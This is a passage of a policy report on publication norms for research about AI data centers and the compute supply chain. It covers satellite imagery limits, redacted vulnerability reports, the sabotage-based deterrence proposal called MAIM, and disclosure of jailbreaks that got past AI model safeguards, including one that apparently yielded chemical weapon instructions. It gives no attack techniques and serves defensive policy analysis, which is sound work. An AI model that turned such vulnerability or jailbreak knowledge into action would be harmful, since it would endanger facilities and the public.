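The episode shows that restricting satellite images could also hinder verification in AI governance. During the hold, anyone repeating the Federation of American Scientists' check on the Ajman data center with new Planet images would have had to request an exception or find another supplier. An international AI agreement whose members relied on American commercial images would face the same problem, because one government could cut off access to them with an email. MigNews reports gaps in coverage well outside the war zone, including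 Cyprus, Crete and an air base in California. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole satellite imagery industry.

### "Hidden by Google"

In April 2026 an Iranian video showed the site of Stargate UAE, the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and described it as "hidden by Google". Public maps often use images that are months or years old, so a new construction site can look like empty desert without anyone having hidden it. Either way, the site's absence from a consumer map did not conceal it from Iran, which had its own images, and if anything the supposed concealment gave Iran something to boast about. The developers had publicly announced the campus in May 2025.

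States are the hardest attackers to hide facilities from, but most people who look at public maps are not states. The best study of what maps offer less capable attackers is still RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004). The US government commissioned it after the September 2001 attacks, when federal agencies were taking maps and data off their websites with no shared test for what to remove.

John Baker, Beth Lachman and their colleagues at RAND examined 629 publicly available federal datasets for information that could help an attacker choose a target and plan an attack. They judged fewer than 6 percent potentially useful. Fewer than 1 percent were both useful and unavailable from other sources, such as companies, state governments, textbooks or a visit to the site, and none was essential to an attacker. They explained that attackers mostly need detailed, current information about a particular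 place, which national maps rarely contain.

The study in effect estimates $s$, the share of uplift that is new, for a whole class of publications and finds it close to zero. But its percentages count datasets, and the few in the last 1 percent could matter more than all the rest. The ratings were expert judgments made before smartphones and AI agents, so the result might differ today. The study's procedure holds up better than its numbers. It told agencies to ask, in order, whether information is useful to an attacker, whether it is unique, and what the public would lose without it.

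In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed HIFLD Open, a free website that had gathered several hundred map layers of American infrastructure, from hospitals to power lines. The department appears to have closed it for administrative reasons, because it no longer saw the site as a priority. It pointed users to the agencies that had produced the data, and volunteers had already copied much of the collection, so attackers and other users lost little beyond convenience. For a county emergency planner with no budget, though, convenience was most of the site's value. The strongest security argument for the closure is that it partly dispersed the data, but the surviving copies weaken that argument.

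### Water, power and nondisclosure agreements

Most secrecy about data centers in the United States is commercial and unrelated to sabotage. Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project, and often apply under a code name or the name of a subsidiary, to keep landowners from raising prices and competitors from learning their plans. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington asked 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers about such agreements, and reported in 2025 that 25 had signed them.

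Residents want to know how much water and power a project will use, who pays for new power lines, and what it costs in lost taxes. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimated in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers.

The dispute in The Dalles, Oregon, shows how weak the case for such secrecy can be. After a reporter for *The Oregonian* asked how much water Google's data centers used, the city sued the newspaper to keep the figure private, calling it a trade secret. It settled in 2022 and released the figure, which showed that the data centers were using more than a quarter of the city's water. An annual total is of no use to a saboteur, and its release has not obviously harmed Google's business.

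A case in West Virginia is closer to the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis. In 2025, state regulators accepted an air permit application with large parts blacked out as confidential business information. The application was for a power plant in Tucker County that is expected to serve a data center. Outsiders can't check the site against the parts they can't read.

States are moving toward both more secrecy and more disclosure about data centers. Florida law lets a company ask development agencies to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. A bill in the state's 2026 session proposed to ban agreements that stop officials from discussing large data centers. West Virginia took zoning power over such projects away from local governments in 2025. California's legislature voted the same year to make data centers report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly out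 of concern for its effect on businesses.

Commercial and security reasons for secrecy usually apply at different times. A nondisclosure agreement usually matters most before construction, when there is no building to attack, and matters little once the company announces the project. A security rule would matter most after the facility is built. It would also cover different facts. Texas, for example, exempts from its public records law the technical details of particular weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That exemption covers a guard schedule or the layout of a site's power connections, but not its total water use. The two reasons overlap on the identity of a site's customers, which is commercially sensitive and could also, as in the Gulf, help an attacker choose which building to hit.

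Secrecy may not even help the developers. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed an agreement covering a development known only as Project Blue. Local reporters used a public record to trace the project to Amazon, and the city council unanimously rejected it in August 2025. Opponents objected mainly over water, but also to the secrecy.

### When critics become suspects

If officials treat facts about a facility as sensitive, they may come to treat people who ask for them as a threat. This has happened with energy projects. In 2010 Pennsylvania's homeland security office was paying a contractor for bulletins about possible threats that included lawful meetings of people opposed to gas drilling. The office shared the bulletins with drilling companies. In an email he mistakenly sent to one of the opponents, the office's director explained that he did not want to help groups "fomenting dissent"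 against those companies. Governor Ed Rendell apologized and ended the contract, and the director resigned.

The FBI's Houston office investigated campaigners against the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2013 and 2014 without the internal approvals its rules required, according to documents *The Guardian* published in 2015.

Neither case involved data centers, but the same confusion could arise there, especially if the federal government designates them as critical infrastructure. To a guard, a resident photographing generators to check them against a permit looks much like someone planning an attack. The Pennsylvania bulletins also suggest that such monitoring is poor security, because listing public meetings makes the rare real threat harder to find.

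### Delay, coarser images and removal

Delaying release has the strongest rationale, but only for information that goes out of date. It works only against attackers who have neither their own satellites nor a friendly supplier of images, and most states able to strike a data center have one or the other. No one has published a measure of its effect. During the war in Gaza, Planet delayed images by 30 days and still kept up extensive coverage, so a fixed delay is at least workable.

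From 1997, a US law called the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers. In practice the limit was two meters, sharp enough to show a building but not the equipment on its roof. Regulators loosened it to 0.4 meters in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling sharper images. A two-meter limit on images of AI data centers would leave their locations visible but hide the cooling units that Epoch AI counts, so it would hinder inspectors more than attackers.

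Blurring only the sensitive places on a map can be worse than doing nothing, because the blurs show where those places are. In 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that Yandex's maps blurred military sites in Israel and Turkey, and he identified more than 300 buildings by looking for the blurs. A map that blurred only AI data centers would reveal their locations in the same way.

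Some evidence supports removing images entirely to protect facilities from armed groups without satellites. In January 2007 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that British troops had found printed Google Earth images of their bases in the homes of insurgents in Basra, Iraq. Google then replaced the pictures with older ones. It is unknown whether attacks became less accurate, but the insurgents had evidently found the images worth printing, and they would have struggled to get them elsewhere in 2007. Information about most facilities is now easier to get from other sources. A large data center appears in permits, company announcements and local news, and people nearby can see it from the road.

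## How have authors of AI compute analyses handled the risk so far?

Authors have followed no common standard for publishing details that outsiders could not easily find, which they may have learned by touring a data center with its security staff or testing the software that chip designers use. Some redacted passages, some wrote only in general terms, and one team promised restraint but linked to its attack code.

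### The Gladstone redactions

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In November 2024 they toured a large data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to learn what it would take to protect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a hostile state could easily exploit the weaknesses of existing sites. They claimed that a cheap attack could cause a long shutdown of a data center worth about $2 billion.

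The brothers told Perrigo, for the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the full text of the report had circulated in the White House in the weeks before publication. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment. The public version replaces the sensitive passages with rows of asterisks, and the lengths of these gaps are randomized, according to a note on the first page. This prevents readers from using a gap's length to test guesses at the missing words, but the surrounding words can still narrow down what is missing.

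Harris and Harris said they had been asked not to share the components or techniques involved because the weaknesses were so serious and so cheap to exploit, but they did not say who asked. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris added that practically every data center still had the weaknesses. In the public version, Harris and Harris offer further information on request but don't explain who would qualify.

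The redactions are uneven. For one kind of server component, the public version names the part and its main supplier, gives the supplier's market share and calls the part a "dream target", but blacks out what an attacker could do with it and some of the recommended short-term safeguards. One argument for naming the part is that Harris and Harris want someone to build an American alternative, and they could hardly persuade Congress or a chip company to pay for one otherwise. Readers need much less detail about the attack on the data center, because the operators are responsible for the fix.

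### Can anyone check the headline claim?

Readers can check only parts of the analysis by Harris and Harris. The two link to public evidence that some equipment has long order backlogs. Their low estimate of the attack's cost comes from one former special forces operator, and their estimate of the outage's length comes from asking the site's security lead. They black out the technique. They also spoke to people responsible for security at other data centers, but their public account of the physical assessment describes a single tour, which is thin support for a claim about "practically every" data center. In the podcast, they gave a higher value for the facility, $10 billion. They may have meant a different kind of site, but readers can't tell.

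The outside comments TIME gathered did not settle much. Greg Allen of CSIS agreed that AI companies' defenses are no match for Chinese intelligence, but his example was criminals stealing data from Nvidia, which has no bearing on sabotage. A former OpenAI researcher had described two security flaws at that company, also without public details. OpenAI replied that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" and that they appeared outdated, which a company might say whether or not the claims were true.

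Edouard Harris made the good point that publishing lets specialists point to a passage and explain why it is wrong, but they can do this only with what is printed. In one passage, he and his brother dispute the usual view of how much an eavesdropper could steal from an isolated computer, but the evidence is blacked out. The only indication they say they can share is a demonstration they watched on a small AI model.

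Gladstone could have shown readers much more about the strength of its evidence without helping an attacker. It could have said how many sites were assessed, how many of the specialists agreed, and whether anyone independent had checked the cost estimate. Gladstone's business is advising on AI security, so readers would reasonably want a second opinion.

A striking claim without a method could still be an information hazard. Potential attackers can learn from it that a search would succeed, as they could from the December 2026 announcement about cryptography, and can infer from the low price that they don't need to be a state. Edouard Harris went further in the interview, describing the attack as within reach of a smart person with a bit of time and money. The claim probably adds little to readers' ability to do harm, because they would still have to find the technique. Its effect on their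 motivation is harder to judge.

The benefit of publishing the Gladstone claim is also smaller than it looks. The companies that announced the cryptographic weaknesses could tell everyone to switch standards, but an operator who reads the Gladstone claim learns that something is wrong without learning what to change. Harris and Harris do recommend involving people with experience of such attacks in the design of new sites, and they write that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. A cheap fix that a limited number of large operators could install is close to an ideal case for coordinated disclosure. TIME's article mentions the White House but no notice to operators in general. If Harris and Harris did notify operators, saying so would have given readers some reassurance without helping attackers.

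### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Harris and Harris wanted to close weaknesses, but a month earlier Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) had argued for leaving some of them open. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they predicted that a major power would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened its survival. They proposed turning this threat into a stable form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

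A simple model shows why the idea seems to require each side to know that it is vulnerable. Suppose a state would gain $G$ by reaching superintelligence first and would lose $C$ if it tried and a rival sabotaged the project, both compared with not trying. If it puts the chance of successful sabotage at $q$, trying is worthwhile when $(1-q)G > qC$, so the threat deters it only if

$$q > \frac{G}{G + C}$$

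If the loss is as large as the gain, the state is deterred only if it thinks sabotage is more likely than not. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, it has to put the chance above 80 percent. Because deterrence depends on the threatened state's own estimate, a rival that finds a weakness and keeps quiet about it does not deter anyone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already accept it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. It predicts that any such regime would be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

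Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage brings no further loss, $C$ is zero in the model, and the threat works only if sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that a state racing under threat would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would face escalating interventions. Both burdens would raise $C$ in the model. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that the threat could be worthwhile without stopping a rival, if it steered the rival away from the riskiest methods.

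Another objection is that nobody would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND argument that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the attacker might provoke a war. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

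The objection most relevant to publication is about what each side can observe. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) distinguishes two errors. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch the rival's data centers and miss a better algorithm. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it had needed much less computing power than rival American models. He also expects progress to come in bursts too quick for spies to follow and to be spread across many laboratories. The spying itself could cause a crisis, because watching a rival's project looks much like stealing from it.

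Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the race itself produces this danger, with or without their proposal. They say a rival should not let AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy, and cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They don't think this line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the limit.

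The answer about vague lines is better than the answer about observation. An ambiguous threat can deter, but a government still has to know what its rival is doing to avoid attacking the wrong thing, and a doctrine that endorses early attacks makes a misreading more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose agreed inspections of data centers and other verification, which they hope deterrence will push states to accept. They may be right, but the inspections would have to be in place before a crisis to help calm it.

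This argument needs very little public detail. Hendrycks and Khoja support the claim of vulnerability with one paragraph of general facts: leading AI projects need huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best hardware is fragile. Their critics argued just as generally, and neither side needed to describe a technique or a weakness at a named site. Deterrence requires mutual knowledge between governments. A government could be more specific through diplomats or, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest for the worst case, through limited early sabotage.

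MAIM undermines the usual reason for publishing a weakness, which is that somebody will fix it, because it asks states not to harden their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The risk that defenders remove, $R$ in the earlier formula, then falls toward zero by design, while terrorists and saboteurs, who are not party to the bargain, can read the same analysis. Operators could guard against them to some extent while staying exposed to attacks by states, because guards and fences stop an arsonist but not a missile. But if Harris and Harris are right that some serious attacks are cheap, separating the two dangers is harder.

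MAIM's critics would deal with the weaknesses differently. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to hide, disperse and harden parts of their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose a more resilient AI ecosystem. Wildeford and Delaney mention, as a risky option, making it hard for an enemy to judge how far American AI has progressed. A government that chose concealment would want fewer public facts about data centers, while one that chose MAIM would want at least its rivals to see them clearly. Epoch AI's open database suits MAIM better than concealment. An author who wants to publish in the interest of national security therefore has to ask which strategy the nation is following, and experts disagree about which it should follow.

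### An ethics statement and a link to the code

In October 2026, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias of Purdue University published *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, a study of how attackers could tamper with chips by compromising the software that engineers use to design them. They sorted such attacks by entry point, design stage and result, and counted 717 possible new ones, of which they rated 60 highly feasible. They tried three in a controlled setting, using open-source tools and made-up designs. The 717 are combinations that their classification allows, and most remain untested. The part defenders can use is a comparison of the attacks with an existing security guide, which shows where current defenses have gaps.

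Their ethics statement follows software security practice. They engaged with the relevant software vendors and wanted them to have a chance to review the findings before wider disclosure. They promised to describe attacks only abstractly and to release no exploit code or sensitive details. The paper's next section, on open science, briefly describes how each of the three attacks works and links to an online repository with the implementations, sample inputs and instructions for reproducing them.

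The two sections are hard to reconcile. The promise may have been meant to cover only commercial products, since the demonstrations used open-source tools. Or the link may be left over from peer review, since the repository is anonymized, as reviewers often require. Neither explanation appears in the paper. Security conferences increasingly ask authors to consider the ethics of their work and to share their code, and a team that handles the two requests separately can easily contradict itself.

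Notifying vendors makes more sense for chip design software than for any other part of the AI compute supply chain, because most chip designers rely on tools from three firms, which can change their own software. But Hashmat and colleagues cite an industry finding that more than 90 percent of codebases in the computer hardware and semiconductor sector include open-source components, and volunteers maintain many such components. The ethics statement mentions vendors but does not name them or describe their response, and it does not mention the volunteers.

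### Threats sorted by attacker

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gives companies a standard to compare themselves with, without describing a weakness at any site. As Harris and Harris summarize it, the report defines security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 3 is for criminal groups, terrorists and insiders, level 4 for most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and level 5 for those powers' top-priority operations. Each level comes with protective measures, such as isolating the computers that store the weights and inspecting devices regularly. An attacker who reads the list learns roughly what any competent security manager would recommend.

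Because the reasoning behind RAND's framework is public, others can criticize it, as Harris and Harris did. They objected that it covers theft but not sabotage, and that it neglects the problems of training a model across several distant sites. Intelligence officials had also told them that states often train or support non-state groups, so the division between levels 3 and 4 does not hold in practice. A former Israeli intelligence operative thought that even people who had read RAND's report underestimated how hard level 5 would be. Edouard Harris hoped his own report would attract this kind of correction from specialists, but RAND's framework is much better placed to receive it.

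Sorting by category also has a drawback, because an operator can't learn from a list of levels that a particular part of its building is exposed. Somebody has to visit to find that out, and Harris and Harris had to protect the findings of such a visit.

### Who heard first, and who checked the decision?

Who saw each analysis first varied with the authors' contacts. Officials saw the full Gladstone text first, and vendors were to see the chip-design findings first. The argument over MAIM was public from the start, and nobody in it mentions a restricted version. Only the vendors were clearly able to fix the problem. White House staff can order a review or ask for money, but they don't install equipment in data centers.

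All of these authors published their conclusions and withheld only techniques, if anything. They did so without a shared rule, which suggests that people who take the risk seriously tend to separate the two on their own. Hashmat and colleagues show that this separation is easy to get wrong in the details.

In explaining their choices, none of the authors mentions a reviewer independent of both themselves and the people with a stake in the findings. Harris and Harris deferred to whoever asked them to withhold the techniques, and Hashmat and colleagues deferred to vendors with products to sell. The requester and the vendors know the subject well but have reasons to prefer silence. The DNA screening team went further by giving its restricted data to a separate body, with terms for eventual release.

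The Gladstone note explains the random lengths of the gaps and sets no date for restoring the text. Readers can't tell from the public version whether an operator has now installed the cheap additions, which would make some of the redactions unnecessary, or whether the weakness is as open as it was in April 2025.

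## What norms should AI researchers follow?

No one appears to have published norms specifically for analyses of AI compute. Existing proposals cover AI research in general, dangerous abilities of AI models, and the exchange of security information between companies and governments. Some of their ideas apply to compute, and the older fields can supply most of the other norms needed. The resulting norms are fairly permissive. Researchers should publish who makes what and, usually, where. If a study compares the weaknesses of named sites, they should tell the owners and publish only the general conclusion. They should not write up methods of attack.

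### What others have proposed

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published a white paper in 2021 with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The coalition treated openness as a spectrum. An author can hold a paper until safeguards exist, release it in stages, wait for an outside event such as another group's paper, or announce in advance a date for releasing it or for reconsidering what to release. The coalition also raised the idea of a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise on difficult cases.

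The coalition also described a problem that compute researchers share. Someone who finds a software flaw usually knows which company to tell, but nobody in particular is responsible for people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video. The coalition warned too that a company might claim to withhold research out of responsibility when it was really protecting its intellectual property. With compute, the owner of the factory or data center is usually the one who benefits commercially from silence, so an author has to be wary of requests to withhold findings as well as of her own motives.

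*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system for reporting abilities of AI models that could seriously threaten public safety, such as help with a cyberattack. A finder reports the ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond, so that they have as much time as possible before the public learns of it.

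O'Brien and colleagues noted that finders have reasons not to report to a government, and that no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too little or to overwhelm the coordinator with reports. The government would be similarly overwhelmed if every think tank sent it every table of market shares, so a norm for compute needs a quick way to clear harmless work.

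Proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal with infrastructure more directly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It recommended that AI companies and governments share information about security incidents and near misses. It cited a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS also recommended that governments map data centers' dependence on components from China. Neither IAPS nor Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a lead agency for AI, addresses what independent researchers should publish if they map these dependencies themselves.

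Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the proposal closest to an independent researcher's situation in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around an AI model's safeguards. It would accept reports from anyone, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once under a limited embargo, and help the finder publish afterward. Their plan assumes that companies can fix a jailbreak fairly quickly, but few supply chain weaknesses can be fixed that fast.

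### Four classes of content

The norms below are this report's own synthesis, and no organization has adopted them. They are based on what a study contains, because a single study often mixes harmless and sensitive material.

| Class of content | What to do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure: who makes an input, with what share, and whether substitutes exist | Publish | The public case for export controls on chipmaking machines |
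| Locations and capacity of facilities | Publish, with a delay or coarser detail in wartime | Planet Labs' delays during the Iran war |
| Comparative fragility: which named sites are least protected, hardest to restore or most important to others | Tell owners and suitable authorities, and publish the general conclusion | The grid regulator's confidential study |
| Methods of attack | Do not write up for publication | The academies' grid committee, which refused to write a "cookbook" |

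A combination of facts can belong to a stricter class than any of its parts. ASML's position as the only maker of EUV machines is a fact about market structure. A list that ranks named factories by how much the world would lose without them is a comparison of their fragility, even if its author calculated the ranking entirely from company reports. The same is true of a table that adds a column on security to a public list of data centers.

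Researchers should be as careful about revealing whose work is done in a named building as they are about revealing comparative fragility. Iran apparently didn't know whose work was done in the data centers it struck in the Gulf. Researchers should also leave out individuals' names and home addresses unless a person's public role is the subject.

Locations are the hardest class to settle. Residents and treaty inspectors need them, and hiding a building that is already in permits and local news does little for its owner. The wartime exception should therefore be narrow. It should begin when a state or armed group is attacking or openly threatening facilities of this kind, and cover only new information, such as recent damage or newly built defenses. An author can also give one total for a region instead of a figure for each site. The exception needs an end or review date so that outsiders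 can tell whether it still applies, which they still can't do with Planet's restrictions.

The rule on methods applies to writing for publication, so a team that comes across a technique during a site visit should still explain it to the operator. If the weakness is in software that a vendor can patch, such as chip design tools, ordinary coordinated disclosure is a better guide than these norms.

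Researchers in rival countries may ignore these norms, but the norms hold back little that those researchers could easily supply. Most of the subject stays open, and the comparisons of fragility that the norms restrict usually depend on site visits and interviews, which a foreigner would struggle to arrange. If an AI agent can put such a comparison together from public records, withholding it achieves little, and the owner needs to hear about it sooner.

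An author who has withheld details can reconsider if someone else publishes them, as in the Partnership on AI's option of waiting for an outside event. The author may still choose not to reprint them, since a clearer version for a larger readership can help an attacker. An author's nationality is a poor guide to these decisions. The Chinese grid paper that alarmed Congress in 2010 rested on a crude model, and an American author could have made the same mistake.

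### Seven steps

The classes lead to a procedure with seven steps:

1. Classify the content before the study begins and again before publication, following biology's move toward earlier review.
2. Check counterfactual availability, as RAND did with federal maps.
3. Find out who can act, including customers who depend on a fix they can't make, as Project Zero's early alerts do.
4. Notify those people, which is the core of coordinated disclosure in software.
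5. Set an embargo tied to remedy time, with a fixed date like Project Zero's and a yearly review like the one that American agencies give the flaws they keep secret.
6. Ask an outside reader to check the draft, a small version of the Partnership on AI's pool of experts.
7. Publish with a statement of what the team withheld, as the researchers who built an AI agent to identify forum users did.

Most studies need only the first two. If a draft contains only publicly available market shares, its author can publish it the same day. The Partnership on AI recommended this kind of quick sorting because researchers avoid a review process that is too cumbersome.

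Authors should read their contracts before starting, because a contract can make the later steps impossible, as the grid committee's did. A funder can cause the opposite problem by requiring a team to publish everything, including details that turn out to be sensitive.

### An invented study: classifying and checking

Suppose a think tank studies 60 large data centers in three countries and finds that 41 rely on one company, Quillfen, for a certain component. The company, component and numbers are invented. The draft contains an estimate of Quillfen's market share, a list of the 41 sites, and a table of how many spare components each site keeps, based on interviews with staff. It also has a page of speculation about how somebody might exploit the dependence.

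The team classifies Quillfen's share as market structure. It classifies the list of 41 sites as comparative fragility because the list shows which buildings share a weakness, even though the addresses are public. The table of spares clearly belongs in the same category. The team deletes the speculative page because it describes a method of attack. The operators need to know that they depend on Quillfen, but they can work out the consequences without that page.

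To check availability, the team asks two colleagues from another project to spend a day using an AI agent to find out who supplies this component to large data centers. The team does not mention Quillfen, because a search that started with the name would be weak evidence of what others could find. The colleagues learn from the trade press that Quillfen is a leading supplier and correctly connect it to 12 of the 41 sites, but they find nothing about spares. Quillfen's position as a leading supplier was therefore already public, while about 70 percent of the list and the entire table of spares are new. If the colleagues had also found Quillfen's share, the team could publish that figure without an embargo.

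The rule of thumb from the expected-value formula is to compare the share of an attacker's uplift that is new with the chance that defenders respond because of the publication. That chance is close to zero for the table of spares, since the team can tell each operator how its own sites compare. Publishing the table would therefore help almost nobody except an attacker. The market share is different because the owners of data centers outside the sample will learn about the problem only if someone publishes it.

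### Who can act, and who would take the report?

Nine companies operate the 41 sites, and each could buy more spares within four months. Two other manufacturers could make a compatible component, but customers would need about three years to test and approve it. Quillfen could keep a larger stock, though it has no commercial reason to help its customers find a rival. A government could pay for some of the testing.

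The team writes to all nine operators on the same day, because the first to hear might otherwise buy up the available spares. Each operator receives the general finding and only the results for its own sites. Quillfen receives the general finding. Nobody on the team trades in Quillfen's shares.

Operators outside the sample are harder to reach, and the strongest practical objection here is that no official body is ready to receive such a report. This is largely correct in the United States, where an author in early December 2026 could consider several recipients, but none was set up for a finding like this one.

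CISA is the most natural choice. Its new strategic plan gives supply chains special attention and promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers, though it barely mentions AI (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). But public discussion of the White House's AI task force has left CISA out. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without the agency, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

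The White House has a new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, but it handles software flaws. When it opened in July, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CERT, which has brokered software fixes since 1988, is better established. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July, researchers from six universities released a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT. CERT would be the right recipient if Quillfen's component had a software flaw, but a lack of competitors is outside its usual work.

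Companies in many industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to create one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector. In February 2026 a CISA official said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In August Americans for Responsible Innovation still described the AI sector as lacking mechanisms for sharing information.

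IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information sharing center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the centers it already has. IT-ISAC is probably the best available route for the Quillfen study because it already exists and technology companies belong to it. The team would have to ask the center to pass on a warning from a nonmember.

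Another possibility is ANCHOR-CI, the council system that replaced the Department of Homeland Security's suspended advisory council in July. Smart Cities Dive lists the new system's members as infrastructure operators, government officials and organizations with direct responsibility for security, which seems to leave out a think tank. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the system also lacks the old council's legal protections.

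Companies also worry about losing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

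Even a renewed law might not help here, because it covers signs of cyber threats and defensive measures, and dependence on one supplier is arguably neither. On November 12, the White House task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

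The gap matters less when the author can identify the people who need to act, as the team can with its nine operators. It matters more for a chokepoint far up the supply chain, where a published conclusion is the only notice most customers will get.

### Authorities with interests of their own

A government that receives a report may also want to use it against other countries. IAPS suggests that the US Commerce Department map data center supply chains, but the same department writes export controls and could treat a warning about a foreign company's supplier as an idea for its next restriction. In a war, an army could use a list of another country's fragile sites to choose targets.

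Agencies may also take an interest in the people around a facility. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that, according to the magazine's sources, designating AI as critical infrastructure would largely serve to increase surveillance of its critics. This is a prediction by opponents of the designation, and supporters say the purpose is protection. But the Pennsylvania bulletins about opponents of gas drilling give authors some reason to be cautious.

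A few limits reduce these risks. Authors should normally tell a site's owner before any government, and should give an authority details only about sites in its own territory. Reports should leave out the names of informants and of residents who helped with the research. In the example, one of the three countries is at war, so the team writes to the operators there and gives everyone else the general finding without site names.

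No authority should have a veto over publication. Researchers should take requests for delay seriously, because officials can see threats that researchers can't, and a month's delay did no obvious harm to the 2005 paper on botulinum toxin in milk. But researchers should ask for reasons and an end date. If officials refuse to give either, researchers should publish the general conclusion on their own timetable.

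### When owners would prefer silence

Owners of vulnerable systems may ignore or suppress a report, and the evidence from AI companies is discouraging. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings without consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems it has already fixed. Both companies also decide for themselves how severe a reported problem is.

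Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why companies leave some warnings unanswered, because a company that has acknowledged a warning is easier to accuse of negligence. Data center operators have the same reason not to reply. Outside pressure seems to help. After the US government reportedly suspended access to one of Anthropic's models over its hacking abilities, the company opened a program for reporting jailbreaks that unlock those abilities, with no confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

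An author can protect the finding by keeping control of the publication date. She should not sign a confidentiality agreement in order to report a problem. If she needs an agreement to visit a site, it should cover only what she learns there, have an end date, and let her inform governments and other affected operators, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend for AI testing.

In the example, the team asks the nine operators to reply within 30 days, and six answer. One offers a tour if the team will keep the entire study confidential, and the team declines. The team then uses IT-ISAC to try again to reach the three that didn't answer.

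The embargo should last as long as the quickest step that reduces the danger. The operators need four months to buy spares, so the team will publish its general conclusion 120 days after sending its letters. Waiting the three years a second supplier needs would be self-defeating, because the two possible rivals cannot start until they learn about the opportunity. If the finding leaks during the embargo, the team will publish the general conclusion at once, with advice to hold more spares.

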